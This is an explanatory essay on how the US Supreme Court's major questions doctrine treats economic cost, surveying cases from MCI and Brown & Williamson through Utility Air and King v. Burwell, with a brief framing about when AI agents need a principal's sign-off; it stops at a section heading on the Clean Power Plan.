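# Economic cost and dollar magnitude in the major questions doctrine, and as a test for when an AI agent must ask

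## What the doctrine asks, and its first cases without a dollar figure, 1986 to 2006

The major questions doctrine is a rule of American administrative law, the body of law that governs federal agencies. *What Makes a Question “Major”?* (Lim, 2026) describes it as requiring clear congressional authorization when the executive branch claims authority of vast economic and political significance. A majority of the Supreme Court first used the name in 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a case about carbon dioxide from power plants. The justices argued over the rule again in February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, where the Court held that an emergency powers statute does not allow the President to impose tariffs.

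The Court has never attached a number to the word "economic" in that formula. Its opinions began to cite sums in the billions in 2014 and 2015, but the older cases they rely on contain no such figure. AI agents also raise the practical question of how large a sum must be before a delegate has to go back and ask. These agents are software systems that act for a person or organisation (the principal) and may need the principal's explicit approval, or sign-off, before taking certain actions.

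### Delegation, deference and clear authorization

Congress delegates power by passing a statute that sets a general goal and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must limit pollutants in outdoor air to levels that protect public health, and EPA works out those levels in parts per million. A company that objects to a rule can sue, and the court then decides whether the statute gave the agency the power it used. In principle, the court does not consider whether the rule is wise.

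The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs that review. *Getting Deference Right*, in National Affairs, explains that the Act sorts agency decisions into law, fact and policy. Courts were to decide questions of law without deferring to the agency, accept findings of fact supported by substantial evidence, and leave policy choices alone unless the agency had abused its discretion.

For forty years Chevron deference complicated the part about law. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) was a dispute over the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. EPA read them to mean a whole plant, so a company could add equipment without a new permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise significantly. The statute did not settle the point, and the Court accepted EPA's reading as reasonable. From then on judges asked whether Congress had directly answered the question before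 them. If it had not, they upheld any permissible answer from the agency, even one they would not have chosen. They treated an ambiguity in a statute as an implied grant of power to the agency that administers it.

The major questions doctrine developed largely as an exception to that theory. The justices reasoned that on some questions, an ambiguity is not enough to imply a grant of authority. The Congressional Research Service (2022) found that the Court had sometimes used the doctrine to hold an agency's reading unreasonable and sometimes to skip the Chevron inquiry altogether, in a way that was arguably "unclear, ad hoc". Griffith and Proctor, in *Deference, Delegation, and Divination*, likewise see the doctrine as a collection of related principles under one label.

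In June 2024 the Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a suit by herring fishing companies over a rule that made them pay for federal monitors on their boats. Judges must now reach their own best reading of a statute, though the agency's view may still persuade them. Agencies therefore no longer get deference on ambiguous statutes, even in small cases, and the major questions doctrine adds something only where judges demand more than the best reading. Lam (2024), in *Economic Significance in the Major Questions Doctrine*, expected *Loper Bright* to strengthen the doctrine, but Levin (2026), in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, concluded after the tariff ruling that it may matter less than it had seemed.

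The doctrine now has two steps, which Chief Justice Roberts laid out in *West Virginia*. A court first decides whether the case is extraordinary. As Jenner & Block's *West Virginia v. EPA* explains, it looks at how broad the claimed power is, at that power's history, and at how much the claim matters economically and politically. If the case is extraordinary, the agency needs "something more than a merely plausible textual basis" (quoted in Barnett and Blackman's 2022 casebook, *Constitutional Law*) and must point to "clear congressional authorization" for the power it claims.

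Courts consider cost at the threshold, when they decide whether a case is extraordinary, and it is one consideration among several. A large sum can help trigger the demand for clear authorization, but it has no bearing on whether a statute meets that demand. Roberts did not say how large a sum counts. Before *West Virginia*, the Congressional Research Service had noted that the Court had never explained when a question becomes significant enough for the doctrine to apply. A Cato Institute commentary, also titled *West Virginia v. EPA*, complained that lower courts still had little guidance after the decision.

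The justices also disagree about how explicit the authorization must be. Justice Gorsuch treats the requirement as a clear-statement rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power. Justice Barrett treats it as part of reading a statute in context, using common sense about what people leave unsaid when they delegate a task, so a statute might grant a major power without a sentence devoted to it. According to a Yale Journal on Regulation commentary on the tariff ruling, most of the justices, and possibly all except Gorsuch, agree with Barrett.

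### What a sum of money can measure

Judges and lawyers often use "the cost" of a government action to mean different things. Six kinds of sum recur in the cases, sorted below by what each measures. The examples come from Lam's survey of the economic facts in the leading decisions.

| Kind of sum | What it counts | Example | Time basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | Money that Congress appropriates or an agency pays out | $46.5 billion in emergency rental aid, in the 2021 eviction case | Total |
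| Compliance cost | What regulated people and firms spend to obey | Up to $710 a day for a herring boat to carry a monitor, in *Loper Bright* | Per day at sea |
| Administrative cost | What government offices spend to run a programme | $21 billion to process operating permits, in a 2014 case on greenhouse gases | Per year |
| Transfer | Money that passes from one party to another | About $430 billion in student debt to be cancelled, in a 2023 case | One-off total |
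| Size of the regulated industry | The value of the business that the agency would govern | "Billions of dollars" invested in railways, in an 1897 case on freight rates | Value at one date |
| Effect on the whole economy | Lost or gained national output | At least $1 trillion less output by 2040, in *West Virginia* | Total over many years |

These kinds of figure are not interchangeable. A compliance cost uses up labour and materials. A cancelled loan uses up very little, since the borrower gains what the lender loses, though taxpayers may care a good deal whether they are the lender or the borrower. Rental aid counts as government spending in the public accounts, but economists count it as a transfer. The size of an industry does not measure a rule's burden, since a trivial labelling requirement for car makers would affect an enormous industry at almost no cost. None of these sums is net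 of benefits. Even Lam's careful survey puts the $21 billion for permits in a column for costs to industry, although the government offices that issue the permits would have borne it.

Annual and total figures need the same care. The line that federal regulatory review uses for a "major rule", $100 million, is an annual effect, while the student debt figure is a single total. To compare the two forms one has to spread the total over a number of years or add the yearly amounts together, normally with a discount rate, because a dollar due later is worth less than a dollar today. If a cost of A dollars recurs each year for n years and the discount rate is r, its present value is

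A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r.

At a 3 percent discount rate over thirty years, the present value of an annual cost is 19.6 times the yearly amount. A single sum of $430 billion is therefore equivalent to about $22 billion a year, almost the same as the $21 billion a year for permits, although the original figures differ by a factor of twenty. The match depends on the rate and period. At 7 percent the multiplier falls to 12.4, and the same $430 billion becomes about $35 billion a year.

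### Breyer's major and interstitial questions

The phrase "major questions" entered the law through an article that Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, published in 1986, two years after *Chevron*. In *Judicial Review of Questions of Law and Policy*, Breyer (1986) gave two reasons for a court to defer to an agency on a point of law. The agency may understand the statute better, perhaps because it helped draft it, or Congress may have wanted the agency to decide. Because Congress seldom says so, Breyer thought judges had to ask what a reasonable legislator would have wanted, and he listed the practical facts that bear on that question.

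One of those facts is the importance of the question. He wrote that Congress is more likely to have "focused upon, and answered, major questions", and to have left interstitial matters, the small gaps between the things a statute settles, to the statute's daily administration. The others are the agency's expertise, the imprecision of the statutory words, whether an answer would clarify a broad area of law, and whether the agency can be trusted to take a balanced view.

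Breyer's list does not include cost. He could consider a question major because it was central to a statute, regardless of its cost. His inference was also milder than the later rule. He concluded from a question's importance that Congress had probably answered it, so a judge should rely less on the agency to find the answer. He did not conclude that an agency loses whenever the answer is unclear, and he allowed that any tangible evidence of what Congress intended would quickly override the whole list.

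### MCI: forty percent of the customers

The Court's first decision in this line of cases concerned telephone prices. The Communications Act of 1934, passed when AT&T held a virtual monopoly, required long-distance carriers to file tariffs (public price schedules) with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and to charge only the filed rates. As competitors arrived, the FCC decided that filing mainly burdened them, and it made filing optional for every carrier except AT&T. It relied on a clause that let it "modify any requirement" of the tariff-filing section.

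In *MCI Telecommunications Corp. v. AT&T* (1994) the Court rejected the policy by five votes to three, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Rate Deals for MCI, Others Ruled Out*. Justice Scalia's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, is mostly about the word "modify", which nearly every dictionary defined as making a moderate change. The only limit Congress had placed on the clause concerned a 120-day notice period, and Scalia found it hard to believe that Congress would guard against so small a change while letting the FCC abolish the filing requirement for all carriers but one.

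Scalia still needed a measure to show that this change was large. "Loss of an entire toenail is insignificant; loss of an entire arm tragic," he wrote. Filing was central to this part of the Act because the rules on overcharges and discrimination depended on public rates. The FCC replied that AT&T still filed, so more than half of all customers bought from a carrier with published prices. Scalia doubted that customers were the right measure, since nearly all carriers were exempt. But even by the FCC's measure, he held, removing the requirement for 40 percent of a major sector was too large a change to count as a modification.

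The policy exempted 40 percent of the market if one counted customers, and every firm but one if one counted carriers. This is an early example of a problem that dollar figures share, since they also depend on what is counted. Scalia did not have to choose between the counts because both supported the same conclusion. Neither measured money, and he judged both against the statutory scheme, not the national economy. He had "considerable sympathy" with the FCC's economic argument that filing discouraged competition, but thought it should be made to Congress. The three dissenters would have upheld the policy as a reasonable reading of the statute under *Chevron*.

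### Brown & Williamson: a significant portion of the economy

Economic language entered the doctrine six years later. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules on the advertising and sale of cigarettes. It reasoned that, under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, nicotine is a "drug" and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Court held 5–4 that Congress had not given the FDA authority over tobacco, according to Ballotpedia's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown and Williamson Tobacco Corporation*.

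Most of Justice O'Connor's opinion does not depend on the industry's size. She reasoned that if cigarettes fell under the Act, the FDA would have to ban them, because it could never find them safe. But Congress had passed several tobacco-specific statutes on the assumption that tobacco would stay on sale, and the FDA had for decades denied having the power it now claimed. She turned to the nature of the question only after making that argument. The FDA was asserting jurisdiction over "an industry constituting a significant portion of the American economy", and, as in *MCI*, she was confident that Congress would not have delegated a decision of such economic and political significance "in so cryptic a fashion".

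O'Connor did not say how large a portion of the economy counts as significant. Lam's entry for the case gives a number for deaths from tobacco, 400,000 a year, but for economic impact it only repeats O'Connor's phrase. That phrase describes the industry's size and leaves out the cost of the FDA's restrictions, which may have been small relative to the industry's sales. The threat of a ban better explains why size mattered. If the FDA's reading of the statute led to prohibition, the whole industry was at stake, and its size was a fair proxy for the consequences. Without that link, O'Connor's sentence would make every rule for a large industry suspect, however light.

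*Brown & Williamson* also tied the economic language to Breyer's article. Bressman, in a Yale Law Journal essay on Breyer's approach to deference, notes that the opinion cites Breyer for the idea that courts should ask whether a question is "important" or "major". Breyer dissented. He accepted that a decision to regulate tobacco had great social consequences, but argued that its importance was no reason to keep it from the agency, because voters could hold the President's administration responsible for it.

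Congress later provided an example of clear authorization. In 2009 it passed a statute that expressly gave the FDA authority over tobacco products, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes. The industry was still large, but its size was no longer an objection to the FDA's jurisdiction.

### Gonzales v. Oregon: importance without money

*Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) had almost nothing to do with economics. Oregon allowed doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients who asked for them. In 2001 the Attorney General declared that such prescriptions were not a legitimate medical use of controlled drugs, and that a doctor who wrote one could lose the federal registration needed to prescribe. He relied on a power to withdraw registrations that were inconsistent with "the public interest".

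The Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy observed that assisted suicide was being earnestly debated across the country, and that its importance made the roundabout form of the claimed delegation "all the more suspect". He added that the Attorney General had no medical expertise, which echoes another item on Breyer's list. Few patients and little money were involved. The question was important because people disagreed deeply about it and because the states had traditionally regulated medicine. A test based only on dollars would have missed the case, which is the strongest evidence from the early period that economic significance was never a necessary condition.

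### American Trucking: large costs under a clear power

*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) is evidence that great cost is not sufficient to trigger the doctrine. In July 1997 EPA tightened the national air standard for ozone and set the first one for fine particles (dust and soot small enough to lodge deep in the lungs). EPA's regulatory impact analysis, the study of costs and benefits that accompanied the rules, estimated that full compliance in 2010 would cost about $37 billion a year for particles and $9.6 billion a year for ozone, in 1990 dollars. EPA did not expect every region to comply by then, and it estimated that partial compliance would cost about $8.6 billion a year for particles and $1.1 billion a year for ozone.

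The higher pair totals more than $46 billion a year. That is close to the $46.5 billion in rental aid from the 2021 eviction case, but the rental aid was a single total and EPA's figure would recur every year.

Industry groups argued that EPA had to weigh such costs when it chose the standards. The Court unanimously disagreed. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and Scalia, writing for the Court, concluded that those words do not allow EPA to consider cost. He also rejected the claim that Congress had given EPA too much power. Because the standards affect the entire national economy, he wrote, Congress had to provide substantial guidance, and the statute did so.

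The opinion's best-known line, that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", has since become a slogan against agencies that claim broad powers. In 2001 Scalia used it to reject the industry's argument that modest words such as "adequate" and "requisite" gave the agency the power to consider costs.

*American Trucking* is not a perfect test, because nobody doubted that EPA could set some kind of air standards, and the dispute was about what it had to consider. The Court had also not yet set out the two steps of *West Virginia*. But the sums were larger than many that later justices treated as alarming, and they did not defeat the standards, because the statute expressly authorized EPA to set them. Breyer agreed with the result but wrote separately to object to the presumption that authority to consider costs must be clear in the text. He thought courts should generally read a silent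 statute to let regulators consider costs.

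## Permit costs and tax credits, 2014 and 2015

*Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), a Clean Air Act case decided thirteen years after *American Trucking*, was the first major questions case with dollar figures in it. Justice Scalia used EPA's own cost estimates to show that EPA had misread the Act's permit rules. A year later, in *King v. Burwell*, Chief Justice Roberts cited the billions of dollars at stake in health insurance tax credits to explain why the Court would not defer to the agency under *Chevron*, though the agency won. That use of dollar figures is largely obsolete now that *Chevron* has been overruled.

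### From car exhaust to office buildings

The dispute began in 2007, when the Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases fall within the Clean Air Act's general definition of "air pollutant". EPA could therefore regulate greenhouse gas emissions from new vehicles if it judged that they contribute to climate change. EPA made that judgment in 2009 and then set standards for cars and light trucks, which took effect on January 2, 2011.

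Other parts of the Act cover stationary sources, such as factories and power plants, which may need two kinds of permit. A company needs a construction permit before it builds or significantly modifies a "major emitting facility", under a programme meant to stop clean air from getting worse. To run a "major source", it needs an operating permit, which gathers all of the plant's obligations into one document. The threshold for "major" is 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant" for a construction permit, or 100 tons for certain types of plant, and 100 tons a year for an operating permit.

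These programmes covered major sources of "any air pollutant", which EPA had long taken to mean any pollutant it regulated under some part of the Act. Greenhouse gases met that description once the car standards took effect in 2011, and EPA concluded that every source able to emit 100 or 250 tons of them a year had automatically become "major". The construction programme covers only areas that meet a national air standard, but every area in the country has always met at least one, so the programme applied nationwide.

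Congress set its tonnage thresholds with pollutants such as sulphur dioxide in mind, which only the largest plants emit in such amounts. Almost all combustion inevitably produces carbon dioxide, as Leiter (2014) explains in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, so a large building with a boiler can cross the same threshold as a power plant. In 2008 EPA told the public that hotels, large shops, and large office and apartment buildings could need greenhouse gas permits. It warned of an "unprecedented expansion of EPA authority" that would still do relatively little to reduce greenhouse gas concentrations.

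### Six million permits

In June 2010, EPA published figures comparing the existing permit programmes with the same programmes if they covered greenhouse gases at the statute's own thresholds. Scalia repeated the figures in his opinion.

| Measure | Before | With greenhouse gases | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications per year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 | About 100 |
| Cost to government of handling them, per year | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion | At least 125 |
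| Sources that need an operating permit | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million | Over 400 |
| Cost to government of handling them, per year | $62 million | $21 billion | About 340 |
| Permitting costs for newly covered sources | None | $147 billion | Not applicable |

EPA also expected delays of a decade in issuing construction permits, which would have brought building projects across the country to a halt.

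Almost all of the increase in administrative cost comes from the increase in the number of buildings needing permits, because the cost per permit would have changed little. Officials spent about $15,000 on each construction application before the change and would have spent about $18,000 after it. The cost per operating permit would have fallen from a little over $4,100 to about $3,400. The administrative cost figures therefore add little information to the count of sources.

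Permitting authorities, usually state agencies, would have paid the administrative costs, which would have risen from $74 million to $22.5 billion a year for the two programmes together. The owners of the newly covered buildings would have paid the $147 billion, about $24,000 each. Scalia described the administrative costs as annual but gave no period for the $147 billion. If the owners would have paid it once, it is equivalent to about $7.5 billion a year over thirty years at a 3 percent discount rate, or a third of the administrative costs. If they would have paid it every year, it is more than six times those costs.

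Leiter cites EPA's October 2009 proposal, which estimated that requiring permits for greenhouse gas emitters above 250 tons would add $257 million a year to permitting authorities' burden. Eight months later, EPA's figure for construction permits was over $1.5 billion. If the two estimates cover the same permits, as they appear to, the later one is nearly six times the earlier. Neither side in the litigation had much reason to question the increase, because EPA needed a high figure to justify relief for small sources and its opponents needed one to show that its reading of the Act was absurd.

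### The power claimed and the rule in force

EPA did not intend to issue six million permits. It published the estimates in the Tailoring Rule, which raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons a year, 1,000 times the statute's lower threshold and 400 times its higher one.

The rule took effect in stages. From January to June 2011, greenhouse gases alone did not bring any new source into the programmes, but plants that already needed a construction permit because of conventional pollutants also had to control their greenhouse gases if they emitted at least 75,000 tons a year. From July 2011, a source with the potential to emit 100,000 tons a year needed permits because of its greenhouse gases alone. EPA said it might later lower this threshold, though not below 50,000 tons for the time being, and in 2012 it decided to keep it unchanged until at least 2016. EPA said it aimed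 to get "as close to the statutory levels as possible", at least up to a point.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld EPA's programme. It thought the statute's text required EPA's reading, and held that the challengers lacked standing to contest the Tailoring Rule because the rule only reduced the burden on industry.

Five justices disagreed. Scalia argued first that the Act did not compel EPA's reading. For decades EPA had read "any air pollutant" more narrowly in the permit programmes than in the general definition, because it would make no sense to require permits for emissions of steam or oxygen, so it could have left out greenhouse gases too. He then held that the Act did not allow EPA's reading either, and set out the permit figures in that part of the opinion.

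Those figures describe the power that EPA claimed under the statute. Scalia's passage on costs contains no estimate for the much milder Tailoring Rule, which was actually in force. He could ignore that rule only if EPA had no authority to adopt it, so the case depended on whether EPA could change the statute's thresholds. Scalia wrote that an agency may fill gaps in a statute but may not replace its numbers, and he found it hard to imagine anything less ambiguous than a figure in tons. He also rejected the idea that EPA was merely choosing which violations to pursue. An agency short of resources may change its own conduct, he wrote, "but it cannot change the law", and the Tailoring Rule tried to make lawful what Congress had forbidden. The Act also lets private citizens sue an unpermitted source, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day, so the owner of a small building could still have been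 sued if EPA had simply chosen not to enforce the permit requirement.

In his view, the need to rewrite the thresholds was evidence that EPA had taken "a wrong interpretive turn". He thought judges should read the Act with the thresholds Congress enacted, and at those thresholds EPA's reading would have led to six million permits.

Measuring a power by its widest possible use makes sense because an agency that could defend a sweeping claim by promising restraint would keep the claim, and a later administration could drop the promise. Scalia objected that EPA would be deciding "on an ongoing basis" how many of the millions of small sources to regulate. The drawback of this measure is that it gives the cost of a programme nobody proposed to run, which will nearly always be larger than the cost of the rule under review.

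Justice Breyer would have let EPA set different thresholds for greenhouse gases. According to *UARG—Not a Chef d'Oeuvre of Opinion Writing* (Oren 2015), he saw the 100- and 250-ton thresholds as a balance between the benefit of covering a source and the burden of the paperwork. He thought they balanced the two badly for greenhouse gases, so EPA had discretion to adjust them. On that view, the relevant cost would be that of the tailored rule. Oren sympathizes with Breyer's aim but doubts his reading, because Congress could have told EPA to set the thresholds by weighing costs and benefits, and instead wrote the numbers into the Act.

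### The part that EPA won

The second half of the case concerned plants that needed a construction permit anyway because of their conventional pollutants. The Act requires these plants to use the "best available control technology" for "each pollutant subject to regulation" under the Act. EPA said those pollutants included greenhouse gases, and seven justices agreed. Justices Alito and Thomas, who had joined Scalia in the first half, dissented from this part.

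These "anyway" sources produced nearly all the emissions the programme covered. The government's lawyer had told the Court that they accounted for about 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from American stationary sources, and that the extra sources in the Tailoring Rule's later stages added only 3 percent. When Scalia announced the decision, he said that EPA was getting almost everything it wanted.

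Leiter traced the 83 and 86 percent figures to their probable origin in EPA's Tailoring Rule. EPA estimated there that anyway sources produced 65 percent of national stationary-source emissions, and that the rule's first two stages together would cover 67 percent. All sources above the statutory thresholds, including the millions of small ones, would account for 78 percent. Dividing 65 and 67 by 78 gives 83 and 86 percent. The figures are therefore shares of the emissions that the Act's permit programmes could reach, which exclude the 22 percent of stationary-source emissions that came from sources below the statutory thresholds.

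The smaller sources that the Act's thresholds would cover but EPA's higher thresholds would exempt produced 11 percent of stationary-source emissions, yet they account for almost all of the $21 billion and the $147 billion. Most of the costs that Scalia recited would therefore have come from permitting these sources, which EPA was trying to avoid and which would have brought little environmental benefit.

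Scalia gave no dollar figure for the technology requirement, the part he upheld. The challengers had warned that EPA could use it to regulate every detail of a factory, down to the light bulbs in its cafeteria. He answered that the requirement did not extend EPA's jurisdiction to "millions of previously unregulated entities" but moderately increased what EPA could ask of plants it already regulated. He also noted limits, including that EPA cannot use the requirement to order a fundamental redesign of a plant. If EPA wanted to exempt greenhouse gas emissions below a minimum level, he said, it had to justify the number, which it had not done for 75,000 tons. An agency can therefore set a numerical threshold where Congress has set none, provided it can explain the figure.

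### How much the money mattered

Scalia found EPA's reading of the permit thresholds unreasonable for two reasons. It would place "plainly excessive demands on limited governmental resources", which he thought was reason enough alone, and it would enormously expand EPA's authority "without clear congressional authorization". He repeated O'Connor's phrases from *Brown & Williamson* about a significant portion of the economy and decisions of vast economic and political significance, and wrote that the Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it assigns such decisions to an agency.

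Scalia used the administrative costs to support his first reason. For the second, the major questions argument, he relied on the number of sources. He wrote that the power to require permits for the construction of "tens of thousands" of small sources and the operation of "millions" was of the kind the Court is reluctant to find in ambiguous text. He did not repeat the $21 billion or $147 billion figures in that argument.

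Scalia also relied on the structure of the statute. An applicant for a construction permit must analyse the project's effect on local air in scientific detail, prove that it will not breach any standard, and install the best available controls. The permitting authority must hold a public hearing and decide within a year. Operating permits carry their own hearings, deadlines and annual certifications. Scalia concluded that Congress had designed these procedures for a relative handful of large sources that could bear the burden. EPA had said much the same, describing the operating programme as "finely crafted for thousands" of sources. It had even conceded that permits at the statutory thresholds would make the programmes "unrecognizable to the Congress that designed" them, a situation Scalia called "singular".

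If each permit had cost ten dollars and taken a minute to issue, the demand on government resources would have been trivial and Scalia's first reason would have disappeared. His second reason would have survived in a weaker form, because EPA would still have claimed authority over six million buildings. The costs were good evidence that the programme could not work as EPA read it, but less important as evidence that the question was major.

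In *American Trucking*, full compliance with the air standards would have cost about twice as much each year as the combined administrative cost in *Utility Air*, but the Court did not count the expense against EPA. The two sums measure different things, since one is mainly a cost to industry and the other a cost to government, but absolute size cannot explain why EPA won in 2001 and lost in 2014. In *Utility Air*, Scalia compared the $21 billion that the programme would have cost under EPA's reading with the $62 million it already cost, as he had compared the detariffing policy in *MCI* with the scheme it altered. A 340-fold increase suggests a different programme from the one Congress enacted, but an increase from $20 billion to $21 billion would not.

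Leiter welcomed the outcome for EPA but objected to this part of the reasoning. Congress often tells agencies to issue broad and costly rules, and she asked whether "all such programs" had become suspect. She saw no objective way for a court to tell that a delegation was too expensive, and she feared that judges would rely on their own views about the proper cost of government. Her criticism is strong against Scalia's general statement about vast significance, because he gave no scale for it, but weaker against the permit figures, which could be compared with a baseline in the programme itself.

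### King v. Burwell: billions of dollars and no deference

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 was designed to avoid a problem that had ruined earlier reforms. In the 1990s several states required insurers to accept everyone and to charge sick people the same as healthy ones. Healthy people then waited until they fell ill to buy insurance, premiums rose, more healthy people left, and insurers pulled out. In Washington State premiums rose by 78 percent in three years, and 17 of 19 private insurers had left the market by 1999. The 2010 Act applied the same rules to insurers, but it also required most people to buy insurance or make a payment, and it gave people with low and middle incomes tax credits to help them afford it.

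People claim the credits through exchanges, the insurance marketplaces in each state. If a state does not set up its own exchange, the federal government must set up "such Exchange" in its place. By 2015, 34 states had left the job to the federal government, according to Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Upholds Validity of Healthcare Tax Credit Regs* (2015). This caused trouble because the formula for the credit refers to insurance bought through "an Exchange established by the State". In 2012, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued a rule that made the credits available on every exchange.

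Four residents of Virginia, which had a federal exchange, sued because they did not want insurance. The Act would have excused them from buying it if it cost more than 8 percent of their income, which it would have without a tax credit but not with one. One appeals court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the IRS under *Chevron*. On the same day, a panel of another appeals court struck down the IRS rule.

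In *King v. Burwell*, decided in June 2015, Roberts wrote for six justices of the Supreme Court. He considered *Chevron* first but refused to apply it. He described the tax credits as one of the Act's central reforms, "involving billions of dollars in spending each year" and affecting what millions of people paid for insurance. He therefore concluded that whether the credits were available on federal exchanges was a question of deep "economic and political significance", and that if Congress had wanted an agency to answer that question, it "surely would have done so expressly". He thought it especially unlikely that Congress had chosen the IRS, which had "no expertise in crafting health insurance policy of this sort".

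Roberts did not say how many billions or cite an estimate. The New York Times reported that Scalia, in dissent, spoke of tens of billions. Ballotpedia's *King v. Burwell* gives an estimate that a ruling against the IRS would have affected 6.4 million people. If their credits came to $20 billion a year, each person would have received about $3,100. That is a believable subsidy for a year's insurance premiums, so Scalia's order of magnitude seems reasonable, though this is only a rough check.

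The word "spending" can also mislead, because the credits, like the rental aid in the 2021 eviction case, are a transfer. Roberts's "billions" described the credits as a whole, but the parties disagreed only about the 34 states with federal exchanges. If only two small states had used federal exchanges, the credits would have been just as large in total, but the amount in dispute would have been much smaller.

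### A sum that settles who decides

After refusing to defer, Roberts had to interpret the statute himself, and he did not rely on the billions of dollars again. He found the words "established by the State" ambiguous in context. He read the instruction to create "such Exchange" as implying that federal and state exchanges were the same. Other provisions implied that credits would be available on both, such as the requirement that every exchange provide a calculator showing the cost of insurance after the credit.

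Roberts then considered the economic consequences of denying the credits. About 87 percent of people who bought insurance on a federal exchange in 2014 used a credit, and without it almost all of them would have become exempt from the requirement to buy insurance. One study predicted that premiums would rise by 47 percent and enrolment would fall by 70 percent. Another predicted a 35 percent rise in premiums and a 69 percent fall in enrolment. Roberts thought it implausible that Congress had intended this result, which would reproduce the collapse that the Act was meant to prevent. He admitted that the challengers' arguments from the Act's plain words were strong, but held that the credits were available in every state, as the IRS had said.

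The Court relied partly on these percentages in ruling for the agency. It had considered the billions of dollars involved only in deciding to answer the question itself rather than defer to the agency.

A large sum can thus lead a court to decide a question itself instead of deferring to the agency, or it can count against the agency unless the statute clearly supports it. In *King*, Roberts used the money for the first purpose, and the agency prevailed. In *Utility Air*, Scalia used the scale of the programme for the second, and the agency lost. *Utility Air* is a less clear example, because Scalia was nominally applying *Chevron* and asking whether EPA's reading was reasonable, but the lack of clear authorization was one of his reasons for finding it unreasonable.

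If Roberts had fully applied *Utility Air*, the IRS should have lost. He found the statute ambiguous, the sum was large, and an ambiguous statute does not clearly grant a major power. The amounts don't explain the different outcomes, since the credits were in the same range as EPA's $21 billion.

A better explanation is that the IRS had not claimed a new power, whereas EPA was extending old permit programmes to buildings that had never needed permits. Congress had created the credits and ordered the Treasury to pay them, and the dispute was about where they applied. A presumption against action on large questions is also much harder to apply when either answer has large economic effects, as in *King*. Upholding the rule committed the government to billions in spending, and striking it down would have withdrawn credits from millions of people and might have wrecked insurance markets in 34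 states.

Although the IRS won, the Court interpreted the statute itself, so a later administration could not replace the rule with a different reasonable reading, as it could have under *Chevron*. Law and Liberty's *There and Back Again (King v. Burwell, Part Two)* made this point soon after the decision and noted the oddity that a supposedly ambiguous phrase had ended up with only one permissible meaning.

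The same essay questioned Roberts's argument about expertise, since the IRS administers tax credits for energy from "geopressurized brine" and special rules for high-technology medical equipment without knowing much about either. The essay also pointed out that the section on the credits expressly authorizes regulations to carry it out. On that view, Congress had expressly delegated the question, so Roberts's claim that it would have done so was beside the point. His best reply would be that a general power to write regulations is not a specific power to decide whether 34 states get the credits. That would require a clearer statement than Congress usually makes, and his main reason for requiring one was the large sum involved.

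### Scalia's dissent

Scalia dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He thought that "an Exchange established by the State" meant an exchange established by a state. The Health Care Blog's *King vs Burwell Supreme Court Backs Federal Health Law Subsidy* (2015) picked out the line it expected readers to remember, in which he accused the majority of rewriting the law and suggested, "We should start calling this law SCOTUScare." (SCOTUS is an abbreviation for the Supreme Court of the United States.)

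The New York Times reported Scalia's complaint that the Court had decided a matter worth tens of billions of dollars that it should have left to Congress. Roberts treated the size of the sum as a reason for judges to decide instead of the agency, while Scalia saw it as a reason for judges to keep to the statute's clear words and let Congress repair them. His position is consistent with *Utility Air*, where he had refused to let EPA replace clear numbers that did not work in practice.

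Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on Scalia's own opinion in *American Trucking*, which held that Congress does not alter the fundamental details of a regulatory scheme in vague or ancillary provisions, or "hide elephants in mouseholes." On the challengers' reading, Roberts reasoned, Congress had hidden the decision to deny credits in 34 states inside the formula for calculating them. The principle therefore helped the agency in *King*, because the major change that Congress was unlikely to have hidden was the loss of the credits.

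### What is left of King's billions after Chevron

Soon after the ruling, a short commentary, *King v Burwell analysis*, suggested that Congress might have to expressly tell courts to defer to agencies if it wanted deference on significant questions involving billions of dollars a year. The commentary assumed that courts would keep deferring in ordinary cases, which they could do until 2024.

In *King*, the Court treated the sum at stake as a reason not to defer to the agency under *Chevron*. *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, so courts no longer owe agencies that deference. The overruling gives no reason to reopen *King*, because the Court there interpreted the statute itself without deferring to the agency.

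A judge could still cite a large sum when deciding how much discretion Congress gave an agency in an express but general grant. The reasoning in *King* suggests reading such a grant narrowly when billions of dollars are at stake. An agency's view can also still persuade a court, but Roberts's remark about the IRS is a reason to give that view less weight when the subject lies outside the agency's expertise, regardless of the sum involved.

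Justice Gorsuch later treated the phrase about billions of dollars as a sign that an agency needs clear authorization. In 2015 the Court had used it only as a reason to interpret the statute itself rather than defer to the IRS. Under the two-step test of *West Virginia*, a lawyer for the four Virginians could argue that the cost of the credits made the case extraordinary and that the IRS therefore needed clear authorization. Because Roberts had found the text ambiguous, the government would have to answer that the case was not extraordinary, since the IRS was only administering a benefit Congress had created, or that the structure of the Act was clear enough even if the disputed phrase was not. Justice Barrett's way of reading a delegation in context would help with the second argument. Without one of these answers, the IRS could now lose the case.

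## The Clean Power Plan and its disputed cost forecasts, 2016 to 2022

EPA's next large climate rule was the Clean Power Plan of 2015, which limited carbon dioxide from existing power plants. In February 2016 the Supreme Court blocked it without giving reasons. Internal memos that became public ten years later show that Chief Justice Roberts cited an estimate that the plan could cost $480 billion. In June 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Court held that EPA had lacked the power to adopt it. By then power companies had met its national target even though the plan was not in force.

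### What the plan required

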